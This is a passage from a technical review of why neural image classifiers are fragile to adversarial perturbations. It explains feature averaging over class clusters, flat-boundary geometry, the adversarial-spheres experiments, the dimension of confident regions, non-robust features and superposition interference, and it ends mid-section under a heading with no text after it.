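Their data have k clusters in d dimensions. The cluster centres all lie at distance √d from the origin, in mutually perpendicular directions. Each cluster belongs to class A or class B, and the numbers of clusters in the two classes differ by at most a constant factor c. To generate an image, one picks a cluster at random and adds independent standard normal noise to each coordinate of its centre. The noise has a total length of about √d, but its standard deviation along any single direction is only 1, so the clusters are very well separated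 when d is large.

The classifier has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, half of which count towards A and half towards B. The network averages the outputs of each half and gives the label with the higher average. Training changes the hidden neurons' weights but not how their outputs are combined.

Earlier work had shown that training can produce fragile networks on data like these. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, studied nearly perpendicular data points. Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2024), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extended the result to clusters with nearly perpendicular centres. Both groups proved that once a network classifies every training image correctly, further training eventually brings it close to a fragile solution, even though robust networks exist for the same data.

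Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured that each neuron in the fragile network aligns with the average of its class's cluster centres. Li, Pan and colleagues prove this for a slightly different setting, where the output weights are not trained. Their proof follows training from small random weights over a finite number of steps.

### How training arrives at the average

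Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. An image activates a neuron when the neuron's weighted sum is positive. For a neuron that counts towards A, each step adds to its weights a small multiple of every A image that activates it and subtracts a small multiple of every B image that activates it.

The starting weights are so small that the first training step almost entirely replaces them. Each A neuron then points partly towards every A cluster, so every A training image activates every A neuron and keeps doing so in later steps. The B images have little further effect on these neurons.

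An image contributes more to a step when the network's score for its correct label is low, and its contribution raises that score. This feedback keeps the scores of all training images nearly equal. Each A cluster therefore contributes almost the same total amount to each A neuron, and the weights approach

w ≈ λ × (sum of the centres of A's clusters) / d

where λ grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps. All the A neurons end up as near copies of one another, and the B neurons do the same with B's centres. Li, Pan and colleagues call this feature averaging. The averaged weights already classify clean images almost perfectly, so further training can keep lowering the loss by making λ larger, without separating the neurons.

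### How far an attacker has to move

An image's coordinates along the k centre directions show why averaging is fragile. An image at the centre of an A cluster has coordinate √d in that cluster's direction and 0 in the others. The averaging network sums the A coordinates and the B coordinates separately and, if either sum is positive, returns the label with the larger sum.

Suppose an attacker lowers every A coordinate by s and raises every B coordinate by s. With k_A clusters in A and k_B in B, the two sums are equal when

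√d − k_A s = k_B s

which gives s = √d / k. The attacker has changed k perpendicular coordinates by this amount, so the perturbation has length √k × s, or √(d/k). A slightly longer one changes the label. No shorter perturbation works from the centre, because this one moves in the direction in which the difference between the sums falls fastest.

With d = 3,072, as for a CIFAR-10 image, and k = 10, the centres are about 55.4 from the origin and the label flips at a distance of about 17.5. If each class has five clusters, the attack lowers the image's own coordinate from 55.4 to 49.9, lowers the other four A coordinates to −5.5 and raises the five B coordinates to 5.5. The A coordinates then add up to 27.7, and so do the B coordinates. These ten small changes add up because the label depends only on the two sums. The altered image is still 17.5 from its own centre and about 72 from the nearest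 B centre.

A classifier that assigns each image to the nearest centre is harder to fool. Two centres are √(2d) apart, so the boundary between them is √(d/2), or about 39.2, from each. To cross it, the attacker has to lower the image's own coordinate by 27.7 and raise one rival coordinate by the same amount. Spreading the changes over many B clusters no longer helps, because the classifier compares centres one at a time.

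The ratio of the two distances is √(k/2). With one cluster per class, k is 2 and averaging does not reduce the distance. With ten clusters the nearest-centre boundary is 2.2 times as far away, and with 100 clusters it is 7.1 times as far.

An older explanation of adversarial examples, from Goodfellow and colleagues, also relies on small changes adding up. They argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly, so tiny changes to many pixels can together change the output a lot. Li, Pan and colleagues derive approximate linearity for networks trained on clustered data, whereas earlier proofs of this kind mostly concerned networks with random weights.

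Training can have outcomes other than averaging, even on these data. Min and Vidal replace the ReLU with a polynomial version that raises its output to a power. They prove that a network of this kind is robust when each neuron follows one cluster centre, and conjecture that training produces approximately such a network when the power is 3 or more. Raising the outputs to a power gives one large response more weight than several small ones with the same sum. For example, if each neuron follows one centre and the network squares the outputs, the flip distance from a centre returns to 39.2.

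### The fragile network has the simpler boundary

When each class is a single Gaussian cloud and the two classes are equally likely, a flat boundary is the most robust. With several clusters per class, flatness can be a weakness. Near the data, the averaging network's boundary is a single flat surface where the two sums are equal. The nearest-centre classifier's boundary has many flat facets, one for each pair of A and B clusters it has to separate, and five clusters per class give 25 such pairs. The nearest-centre classifier is more robust even though its boundary is more complex, contrary to the boundary-area argument that a larger boundary increases risk.

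However, the number of components does not explain the difference, because each class's region has one component under both classifiers. The averaging network's region for A is the intersection of two half-spaces, one where the A sum is positive and one where it is larger than the B sum, so it has one component. The nearest-centre region for A also has one component, because the midpoint between two A centres is 39.2 from both and about 67.9 from every B centre. The same holds for B.

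A robust classifier for these data can also have many components. As in the earlier construction, it can put a ball around each A group. If distance is measured only along the ten centre directions, the five balls can have a radius of 38.8 without touching.

| Classifier, d = 3,072 and k = 10 | Components of A and B | Shortest distance from a centre to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 1 and 1 | 17.5 |
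| Nearest centre | 1 and 1 | 39.2 |
| Ball around each A centre | 5 and 1 | 38.8 |

Joining clusters into one region is therefore harmless here if the boundary still follows each cluster. The weakness comes from using a single direction for all of a class's clusters. Feature averaging supports the merging explanation only if "merging" refers to what the neurons respond to, not to the number of components in input space.

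### The limits of the proof

The theorem on averaging requires the dimension d to be at least of order k¹⁰ and the number of training images to be at least of order k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. If the constants were 1, ten clusters would require ten billion dimensions and ten million images. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, must be at most of order 1/d², and the starting weights must be very small. Li, Pan and colleagues note that they chose these conditions to make the calculations tractable and that weaker ones may suffice.

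Their simulations support this. With 3,072 dimensions, ten clusters and only 1,000 training images, the trained neurons still aligned with class averages. The alignment persisted with 50,000 images, with centres of unequal length (the longest more than twice the shortest), and with centres tilted slightly so that the cosine of the angle between any two was 0.009. Further runs led them to conclude that a small learning rate and small starting weights are necessary, but practical training often departs from both.

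The assumption that cluster centres are perpendicular is the hardest to reconcile with photographs. Pixel values are never negative, so two images are perpendicular in input space only if every pixel value is zero in at least one of them. Subtracting the average image removes much of this overlap but doesn't make clusters perpendicular. The assumption is more plausible in the feature space of a trained network. Li, Pan and colleagues found that the features of CIFAR-10 images from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, are much more correlated within classes than between them.

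The proof also shows how the distances change with k, but its constants are too loose to compare networks with ten clusters. For equal numbers of A and B clusters, the attack in the proof has length 4√(d/k), which is about 70 in the example above, while the flip happens at 17.5. For a network trained to separate the clusters, the proof guarantees robustness only up to √d/10, or about 5.5. This guaranteed distance exceeds the attack length only when k is above 1,600. For ten clusters, the evidence comes from the direct calculation and the experiments.

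### Training with a label for every cluster

If averaging causes the weakness, a network that has to tell the clusters apart should be more robust. Li, Pan and colleagues prove this for the same data. They label each training image with its cluster, one of k, and train a network with a separate output for each cluster. Each neuron then aligns with a single centre. To obtain a two-class label, they convert the outputs into probabilities, add those of the A clusters and subtract those of the B clusters. This classifier withstands perturbations of order √d, which is the best possible order because the centres are only √(2d) apart.

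Cluster labels do not guarantee this outcome. Proposition 4.8 in the same paper describes a network that predicts the cluster almost perfectly, with a loss close to zero, but remains fragile on the two-class task. The output for each cluster in this network has the weights

(centre of the cluster) + (sum of all the centres in its class)

At the centre of an A cluster, the correct output is 2d, the outputs for the other A clusters are d, and those for the B clusters are 0. The network therefore identifies the correct cluster by a wide margin, but much of each output still comes from the class sum.

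To change the two-class label, an attacker has to bring one B output level with the correct one, closing a gap of 2d. The weights of these two outputs differ by 2 in the directions of their own centres, and by 1 in the directions of the remaining k − 2 centres. The difference therefore has length √((k + 6)d), and the gap closes at a distance of

2d / √((k + 6)d) = 2√(d/(k + 6))

For d = 3,072 and k = 10, this distance is about 27.7, between the averaging network's 17.5 and the nearest-centre rule's 39.2. As k grows, it approaches twice the averaging distance, so it shrinks in the same way. The network and the robust one fit the training labels equally well, so the labels produce robustness only together with gradient descent's preference for certain solutions.

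Adversarial training can also separate the clusters. In a simulation with 3,072 dimensions and ten clusters, Li, Pan and colleagues found that a training budget of 40 worked best, close to the nearest-centre rule's 39.2. The neurons became more specialized, but less so than in the network trained on cluster labels, which was also slightly more robust.

### Experiments with two labels and ten

Li, Pan and colleagues then compared networks trained on two labels with networks trained on ten. In the simulated data, each of the two classes contained five clusters. For MNIST, the two-class task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and for CIFAR-10 it was to tell the first five classes from the last five. They trained ResNet18 networks, smaller relatives of ResNet-50, from scratch on both image datasets. To compare the two-class and ten-class networks on the same task, they added five of the ten-class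 network's outputs and subtracted the other five.

They attacked both kinds of network with PGD over a range of ℓ2 budgets. As the budget grew, the network trained on ten labels kept a higher robust accuracy on the simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Attacks with ℓ∞ budgets gave the same ranking on the two image datasets.

To examine the weights, the researchers ran a separate experiment in which they replaced the last layer of a ResNet18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with the two-layer network from their theory, and trained only this new part. They used the average features of each CIFAR-10 class as its cluster centre. With two labels, each neuron aligned about equally with all five centres on its side, whereas with ten labels, each group of neurons aligned mainly with one centre. The pattern was the same with CLIP features. Averaging can therefore occur when a small classifier sits on top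 of realistic features, but the experiment does not establish that it occurs inside a ResNet18 trained from scratch, the network whose robustness they measured.

Ten labels may have helped for reasons other than averaging. Ten equally common labels carry about 3.3 bits of information per image, while two carry 1 bit, and the extra information may lead a network to learn more robust features in general. A control with ten labels that cut across the clusters would help separate the effect of having more labels from the effect of matching them to the clusters. One could make such labels by splitting each side into five random groups.

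Adding classes does not generally make a network more robust. Li, Fan and colleagues trained nine MNIST classifiers on two to ten digits and found that robustness fell as they added digits, even with the training set fixed at 10,000 images. Each added digit gave the attacker another wrong label to aim for. Li, Pan and colleagues avoid these extra targets by scoring both networks on the same two labels.

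They combine the ten outputs by a different rule from the one in their theorem, which creates another problem. If each neuron follows exactly one centre and the network adds the outputs, an attacker can again spread a small change over all the B clusters. From the centre of an A cluster, the label flips at a distance of √(d/(1 + k_B)), or about 22.6 with five B clusters. That is better than 17.5 but far below the 39.2 that the same neurons would give if the highest single output decided the label. The simulated comparison may therefore understate the benefit of separating the clusters.

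In the ResNet18 networks, adding and subtracting outputs gives a score that is still linear in the last layer's features, so the converted network has a flat boundary in that space, just like the network trained on two labels. Any gain in robustness must therefore come from how the earlier layers arrange the images. The experiment did not measure whether the boundary in input space became more complex.

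Using PGD also leaves some doubt, because training on different labels may change how informative the gradients are to the attack. Evaluating with AutoAttack would help rule out the possibility that the two-label network only appears weaker because PGD finds its boundary more easily.

The CIFAR-10 task is also artificial. It groups cats with aeroplanes and dogs with ships, so each of its two classes contains five kinds of object with little in common. An ordinary class such as "dog" may also have several clusters, but they share features that a network can use for all of them. Averaging over such clusters may reduce robustness less than averaging over unrelated objects.

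### Whether averaging is large enough to explain the weakness

In the simulated data, a typical image, including its noise, has a length of about √(2d), or 78.4. With ten clusters, a change of length 17.5, about 22% of the typical length, flips the averaging network's label. Real networks are far more fragile. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Fawzi and colleagues, perturbations of 0.02% of the typical image length changed an ordinary network's label for a quarter of the images.

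More clusters would narrow the gap but not close it, because a space of 3,072 dimensions can hold at most 3,072 perpendicular centres. Even with that many, the averaging network's flip distance would be 1, about 1.3% of the image length, which is still more than 60 times the distance measured in the real network.

This comparison assumes that real clusters are spaced like the simulated ones. Real clusters may lie much closer together relative to the length of an image, which would shorten every distance in the calculation, including the distance for the nearest-centre rule. Averaging might also happen in a later feature space, after earlier layers have amplified a tiny change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Much of the vulnerability would then come from that amplification, which the two-layer theory does not model.

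## The case that the number of regions does not matter

A network that averages over a class's clusters is fragile even though each of its classes has a single region. The third view holds that this is typical, because small margins have causes that affect any boundary, however many regions a class has. The simplest support for this view is a calculation with one flat boundary. Rival explanations of adversarial examples that do not involve the number of regions also support it.

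### One flat boundary in 3,072 dimensions

Suppose the data follow a standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier assigns a point to class A if its first coordinate is positive and to class B if it is negative. Each class is one connected region. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, no other boundary between two equally likely classes lets a perturbation of a given size change the label of a smaller share of the data.

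A point's distance to this boundary is the absolute value of its first coordinate. Half of all draws from a standard normal distribution fall between −0.67 and 0.67, so half of the points lie within 0.67 of the boundary. A point's length depends on all 3072 coordinates, whose squares average 1, so a typical length is √3072, or about 55. A change of 1.2% of that length is enough to relabel half of the points. With the 150,528 dimensions of an ImageNet image, the typical length is 388, and 0.67 is only 0.17% of it.

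Real networks are even more fragile. A quarter of the Gaussian points lie within 0.32 of the flat boundary, which is 0.58% of the points' typical length. That percentage is about 29 times the relative distance that Fawzi and colleagues measured for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Classes with one simple region each can therefore have small relative margins, but this calculation doesn't explain margins as small as the measured ones.

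The example is also a weak analogy if the true classes meet at the flat boundary, because a point that crosses it then changes class and its new label is correct. An adversarial picture of a panda still shows a panda, even though the network labels it as something else. A closer analogy would use a task where a small step changes the network's label but not the true class.

### Two spheres and an ellipsoid

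*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, uses a synthetic task in which a classifier must tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. The spheres are in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3. The attack moves a point along its own sphere, so the point's true class cannot change and every successful attack produces a real classification error.

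One of their networks squares the output of each hidden unit and adds up the results. After a rotation of the axes, its decision boundary is

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² = 1

where the z's are the coordinates of the point and the α's are coefficients that depend on the network's weights. This surface is an ellipsoid. Everything inside it gets the "inner" label and everything outside gets the "outer" label, so each class has exactly one component.

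A point where the inner sphere meets axis i has z_i = 1 and all other coordinates 0. The sum there is α_i, so the network labels the point correctly only if α_i is at most 1. At the matching point on the outer sphere, the sum is 1.69α_i and must be at least 1, so α_i must be at least 0.59. The network makes no errors on either sphere exactly when all 500 coefficients lie between 0.59 and 1.

After training on a million points, the network labelled 20 million random test points without error, yet most of its coefficients were outside the permitted range. The paper's text gives 325 wrong coefficients out of 500 and an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰, while a figure caption gives 394 and 10⁻¹¹.

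Wrong coefficients rarely cause errors on random points because a random point's squared length is spread almost evenly over the axes. The sum is therefore close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high offset others that are too low. Suppose half of the coefficients are 1.1 and half are 0.49, so that all 500 are wrong but their average is 0.795. A typical inner point has a sum of 0.795 and gets the right label. To raise the sum to 1, an attacker has to increase the share of squared length on the 1.1 axes from 50% to 84%. Fewer than one in 10³⁰ random points would have such an uneven split, but the attacker can reach it with a move of about 0.37, compared with a distance of about 1.41 between two random points on the inner sphere.

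The nearby errors in this network come from the training objective and cannot come from extra regions. With an unlimited supply of fresh points, the same network reached a perfect solution. But when Gilmer and colleagues started training from a perfect solution, the average loss kept falling while coefficients drifted out of range, and after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

An ordinary ReLU network with two hidden layers also made no errors on 20 million test points, but the mean distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error the attack found was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The researchers did not count this network's components, so the ellipsoid is clearer evidence for the third view.

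### A small error rate puts errors near most points

Gilmer and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for errors of any shape. If a network mislabels a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the mean distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The errors lie farthest away on average when they form a single cap, the part of the sphere beyond one flat cut. Scattering the same share of errors over the sphere can only bring them closer. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% gives a limit of about 0.10. Doubling that distance would require an error rate below 2 in a million.

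The group trained 60 networks of three designs and compared them with this limit. All of them, from the quadratic network to an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters, were close to it. Their errors were therefore hardly nearer to a typical point than a single cap of the same size would have been. If scattering the errors across many pieces had made these networks much more vulnerable, the measured distances would have been well below the limit.

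The result does not apply directly to photographs, because a sphere extends equally in all directions and image data do not. For MNIST, the researchers constructed a set containing 1% of the images, at a mean distance of 6.59 from the data. An ordinary network mislabelled 0.7% of the images, but the mean distance from the data to its errors was only 1.3. The error rate therefore does not explain the roughly fivefold difference in distance, which could be due to the shape of the boundary.

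Nearby errors are not inevitable on the spheres either. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that links any two points closer together than a set threshold. Random points on the inner sphere are about 1.41 apart, and those on the outer sphere are about 1.84 apart. With a threshold just above 1.41, the inner points form one dense group and the outer points stay isolated. The paper argues that the resulting classifier, trained on a modest amount of data, makes almost no errors even under attack. Copying the label of the nearest training point fails because a typical outer point is closer to the inner points (about 1.64) than to other outer points.

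### More pixels, smaller changes per pixel

The flat-boundary example suggests that images with more pixels should be easier to attack. Several theorems lead to the same conclusion using concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly every point lies close to any set that fills half of the space. These theorems hold however a classifier divides the space, regardless of the number of components. But they assume that the images of a class are not too concentrated in a small part of input space.

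Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, found that real images violate this assumption. They estimated the volume of a box around each class and found that it shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. With these volumes, one well-known theorem's lower bound on the chance of an adversarial example is negative, so it guarantees nothing.

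They then tested the effect of resolution directly by reducing the same images to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side and training 192 networks on three datasets. For each network, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that PGD needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. For the most robust network at each resolution, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 to more than 20 from the smallest images to the largest.

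Although the change per pixel fell as the images got larger, the total ℓ2 length of the perturbation grew by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7, because the largest images have 39 times as many pixel values as the smallest. The ℓ2 length of the images grew by a factor of about 6, so for these robust networks the margin shrank only relative to the length of the image. Some ordinary networks did lose margin in absolute terms. For example, the perturbation needed for an ordinary ResNet-50 became about 45% shorter on a dataset where the task was to identify which generator had produced an image.

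Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the images or the design of the networks.

### The dimension of a class's confident region

All ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have the same 3,072 input dimensions, so input dimension cannot explain why some are more robust than others. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead consider the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold, the set of inputs it confidently assigns to a class. For CIFAR-10, this set includes every input to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly change the pixels in the direction that raises the probability, until it passes 90%.

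They estimate the dimension of the set in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on of the samples along their principal directions, the perpendicular directions that best describe their spread:

participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. If they vary in two directions with variances 1 and 0.1, it is about 1.2, because the second direction adds little variance.

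The two-nearest-neighbour estimate uses distances between nearby samples. It divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by the distance to its nearest. In a set of dimension d, this ratio exceeds a value m with probability m⁻ᵈ, so the median ratio is 1.41 when d is 2 and 1.035 when d is 20. Fitting the distribution of the ratios gives d. For points on a circle, the participation ratio is 2, because the points spread equally in two directions, while the two-nearest-neighbour estimate is 1, because one number fixes a position on the curve. The number of samples the two-nearest-neighbour estimate needs grows exponentially with dimension, so its large values are lower bounds.

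| CIFAR-10 set | Participation ratio | Two-nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images of one class | about 10 | about 20 to 24 |
| Confident set, ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Confident set, most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 or more |

Across 18 networks, most of them from RobustBench, both estimates fell as robust accuracy rose. Salvatore and colleagues found the same trend on ImageNet, where they used only the participation ratio. The ratio was above 130,000 for an ordinary ResNet-50, compared with about 20 for natural images.

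The dimension also varies between classes. In a network with 43.21% robust accuracy, the participation ratio was 3,016 for frogs and 1,397 for dogs. In another with 71.07%, it was 140 for horses, 133 for dogs and 80 for deer. Samples from the last three sets looked like recognizable animals, while samples from high-dimensional sets looked like noise.

The comparison uses each network's overall robust accuracy, so these class differences do not show which classes are weakest. The explanation also applies more to the class an attacker aims for than to the class of the original image. If the "frog" set passes close to most points, an attacker can easily get other images classified as frogs, but images of frogs may still be hard to push into another class.

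### Why a high-dimensional set passes close to most points

In three dimensions, the distance from a point to a line depends on the two coordinates perpendicular to the line, while the distance to a plane depends on only one. Each dimension added to a set leaves one fewer coordinate in which the point can be separated from it.

Salvatore and colleagues calculate this for a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in the box of CIFAR-10 images. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6, so the perpendicular part of the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is

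(3,072 − d) / 6

This part of the squared distance is about 510 for d = 10 and 2 for d = 3,060. The second part depends on how far the ellipsoid extends in its own directions. With both parts included, the squared distance in the simulation fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions, so the distance itself fell from about 22 to 7. Both distances are far above the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5, so the toy model reproduces the trend but not the size of real adversarial perturbations.

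In trained networks, the squared distance from a noise image to the confident set ranged from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets to nearly zero for the highest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. The resolution experiments by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues are consistent with these results. At 400 pixels per side, the perturbation needed to force one particular wrong label was on average only about 1.5 to 2 times as long as the one needed to force any wrong label at all, so most images are not much farther from a chosen class than from the nearest one.

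If a continuous network gives a class a probability above 90% on one input, it also does so on every input close enough to it. Every non-empty confident set therefore contains a small ball and, in the strict sense, has all 3,072 dimensions. The dimension estimates describe how widely and evenly the samples spread.

The sampling method may inflate the participation ratios used to estimate dimension. A million images of pure noise would have a ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the ordinary network's 3,060. The search for that network barely has to move from its starting noise, so the samples may mostly reflect the noise. In robust networks the search travels farther, which can lower the ratio. If so, the method itself produces part of the correlation between dimension and distance.

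The participation ratio also pools samples from all parts of a set. A class with thousands of small, separate regions scattered across input space could have a ratio as high as a class with one large region, so a high value is not evidence that a class has only one region.

### Features that predict the label but break easily

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial vulnerability to the data. It defines a feature as any function that turns an image into a number, such as a score for how furry an animal looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it remains correlated under the worst allowed perturbation. Ordinary training encourages a classifier to use every useful feature, including the non-robust ones whose correlation with the label an attacker can reverse.

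Their main experiment used CIFAR-10. They gave each training image a random new label, then perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it that label. A picture of a dog might be labelled a cat, for example, and to a person almost all the new labels look wrong. A network trained on this set still reached 63.3% accuracy on normal, correctly labelled test images, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing.

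The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that help classify real photographs. Some robust features can also enter the perturbations and raise accuracy slightly. To rule this out, Ilyas and colleagues also assigned the wrong labels by a fixed rule, so that all images from one class received the same wrong label. Accuracy was still 43.7%, although robust features could now only lower it.

The experiment shows that networks can learn from non-robust features, but it does not show that all adversarial examples exploit them. The group accepts that there may be other causes, and cites Preetum Nakkiran's adversarial examples, which do not use such features.

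Their theoretical model has two Gaussian classes and one flat boundary. The effect appears in a version with two numbers per image. Suppose the first number averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.02 in A and −0.02 in B, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The most accurate classifier adds the first number to 200 times the second and returns A if the result is positive. It labels 98.7% of the images correctly.

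At the centre of class A, the result is 1 + 4 = 5. Changing the second number alters the result 200 times as fast as changing the first, so a perturbation of 0.025 is enough to flip the label. A classifier that uses only the first number is right for 84.1% of the images, but flipping its label takes a perturbation of 1, 40 times as large. Both classifiers have a flat boundary and one component per class. The more accurate one is fragile because it relies on a small but very consistent difference between the classes.

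### Features that share dimensions

How a network stores a feature can also affect how easy the feature is to manipulate. A layer with m units can represent more than m features if their directions in feature space are not all perpendicular, an arrangement called superposition. Changing one feature then alters the values the network computes for others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* that attackers exploit this interference.

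Suppose a network must find the largest of four numbers after passing them through a layer with two units. It stores the first number as a step right, the second as a step up, the third as a step left and the fourth as a step down. Its score is x₁ − x₃ for the first class and x₂ − x₄ for the second. For the input (1, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2), these scores are 0.8 and 0.6, so the network correctly chooses the first class.

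An attacker lowers the first and fourth numbers by 0.05 and raises the second and third by 0.05. The input becomes (0.95, 0.85, 0.25, 0.15) and both scores are 0.7, so any further change in the same direction flips the label, even though the first number is still the largest. In a network that stored all four numbers separately, the attacker would need changes of 0.1, at which point the first two numbers themselves would be equal.

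Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on a similar task, where the correct class is the group of inputs with the largest sum. They derived the best perturbation from the stored directions. The perturbations that PGD found pointed almost the same way, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, compared with 0 for random perturbations. When the layer had as many units as there were classes, the network stored each class separately, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial example.

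The main version of this network is linear from the inputs to the scores, so its decision regions in input space are convex, just as regions in the last feature space are, and each class has one component. With the number of units fixed, robust accuracy fell as the researchers added classes. Vulnerability therefore varied widely while the number of components per class stayed at one.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. The researchers trained a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, on CIFAR-10. They then replaced its last layer with a linear bottleneck of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions and kept the rest fixed. Narrowing the bottleneck reduced the share of correctly classified images that withstood attack, but it also lowered clean accuracy, from 81% with ten dimensions to 54% with two. Because the researchers forced the class features to overlap,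 the experiment does not show how much interference contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary networks.

Adversarial vulnerability does not require interference either. The same group trained a small network to add numbers modulo a fixed value. The network stored its features in perpendicular directions but still made errors after small perturbations.

A perturbation designed for one network often fools another. Both feature accounts offer a reason for this, while the number of components does not explain it by itself. Ilyas and colleagues attribute it to networks learning the same non-robust features from similar data. In the small networks of Stevinson and colleagues, strongly correlated inputs led separately trained networks to arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 94% of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated inputs, the arrangements differed and only 18% of attacks transferred.

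### Boundaries that lie close to the images

In the example with two numbers per image, the accurate classifier's boundary runs almost parallel to the direction in which the data vary most and, in the other direction, passes close to nearly all the images. Tanay and Griffin (2016) generalized this explanation in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*. Images vary a lot in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others. Tilting a boundary towards a direction of low variance may change few labels, so training does little to prevent it, but it can greatly reduce the margins.

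The dimpled manifold model, which Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed in 2021, applies a similar idea to curved boundaries. It assumes that natural images lie near an image manifold, a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. In this model, training first brings the decision boundary close to the manifold, then bends it into shallow dimples that place, for example, cat images just on one side and dog images just on the other. The shortest path from an image across the boundary is nearly perpendicular to the manifold, so the perturbed image lies off the manifold. A single continuous boundary with one connected region on each side can therefore produce adversarial examples.

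The measurements by Fawzi and colleagues fit both ideas, since their ordinary network was much less robust to arbitrary perturbations than to changes that stayed among generated images. In the two-sphere task, the attack found errors on the spheres themselves, so adversarial examples do not have to leave the surface.

### Whether these causes leave a role for regions

Most of these accounts are geometric. Boundary tilting and the dimpled manifold model describe where the boundary lies relative to the images. The dimension account describes the extent of a region. Interference determines which way the boundary faces, because the best perturbation in the small linear networks is perpendicular to the boundary. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues concerns patterns in the data, not boundaries, but their Gaussian model is geometric, since vulnerability in it comes from a mismatch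 between the attacker's measure of distance and the one suited to the data. These accounts conflict with the idea that the number of regions is what matters, but not with geometric explanations in general.

Supporters of the other two explanations can go further and accept dimension and features as causes. An attack succeeds only by crossing the boundary, so these causes must work by changing where the boundary lies. This link is already explicit in the merging explanation, where feature averaging produces a boundary that does not follow the separate clusters.

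The link to the fragmentation explanation is more speculative. A network that relies on many brittle patterns might give a class a separate region of input space wherever one of those patterns is strong, and the extra boundary around these regions would reduce the margins. But the patterns could produce the extra regions and the small margins independently, in which case the number of regions would correlate with vulnerability without contributing to it. The linear networks show that shared features can cause vulnerability without any extra regions. For deep networks, the disagreement is over whether two networks that rely on the same features, but divide their classes into different numbers of regions, would have different margins.

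## How boundary geometry and class clusters are measured

To learn whether networks with different numbers of regions also have different margins, researchers have to estimate both from a sample of points, because nobody can draw a boundary in 3,072 dimensions or list all the points of a region. The results depend heavily on how researchers choose the points.

### Why random noise misses the boundary

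The simplest test adds random noise to an image and checks whether the label changes. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that this almost never reveals a nearby flat boundary. Suppose the boundary is at distance ε from an image with n dimensions, and the noise comes evenly from a ball of radius δ around it. The chance of landing on the other side is at most

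½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball five times as wide as the margin, this is about 3 in 10²⁸. Random noise of length δ spreads over all n dimensions, so its component in any one direction is typically about δ/√n, which is 1/55 of its length on CIFAR-10 and 1/388 on ImageNet. An attacker puts the whole length into the direction that leads straight to the boundary.

Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network for each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, and a gradient attack fooled these networks on about 90% of test images. They tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. With noise up to twice as long as the successful attack, only 0.17% of these images ever changed label. This rose to 2.57% at five times the length and 40.57% at ten times. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, noise ten times as long as the attack changed the label of only 2.5% of images.

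These rates are low, but the CIFAR-10 rates are far above the formula's limit. At ten times the length, 2,000 samples near a flat boundary should succeed for at most one image in 5,000. Either the boundary bends towards many of the images, or the attack failed to find the shortest perturbation. If every perturbation it found were 60% longer than necessary, flat boundaries would produce a rate of about 41% at ten times the length. A 60% overshoot can't explain the rate at five times the length, which would require much larger overshoots on a few images.

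### What stability under noise measures

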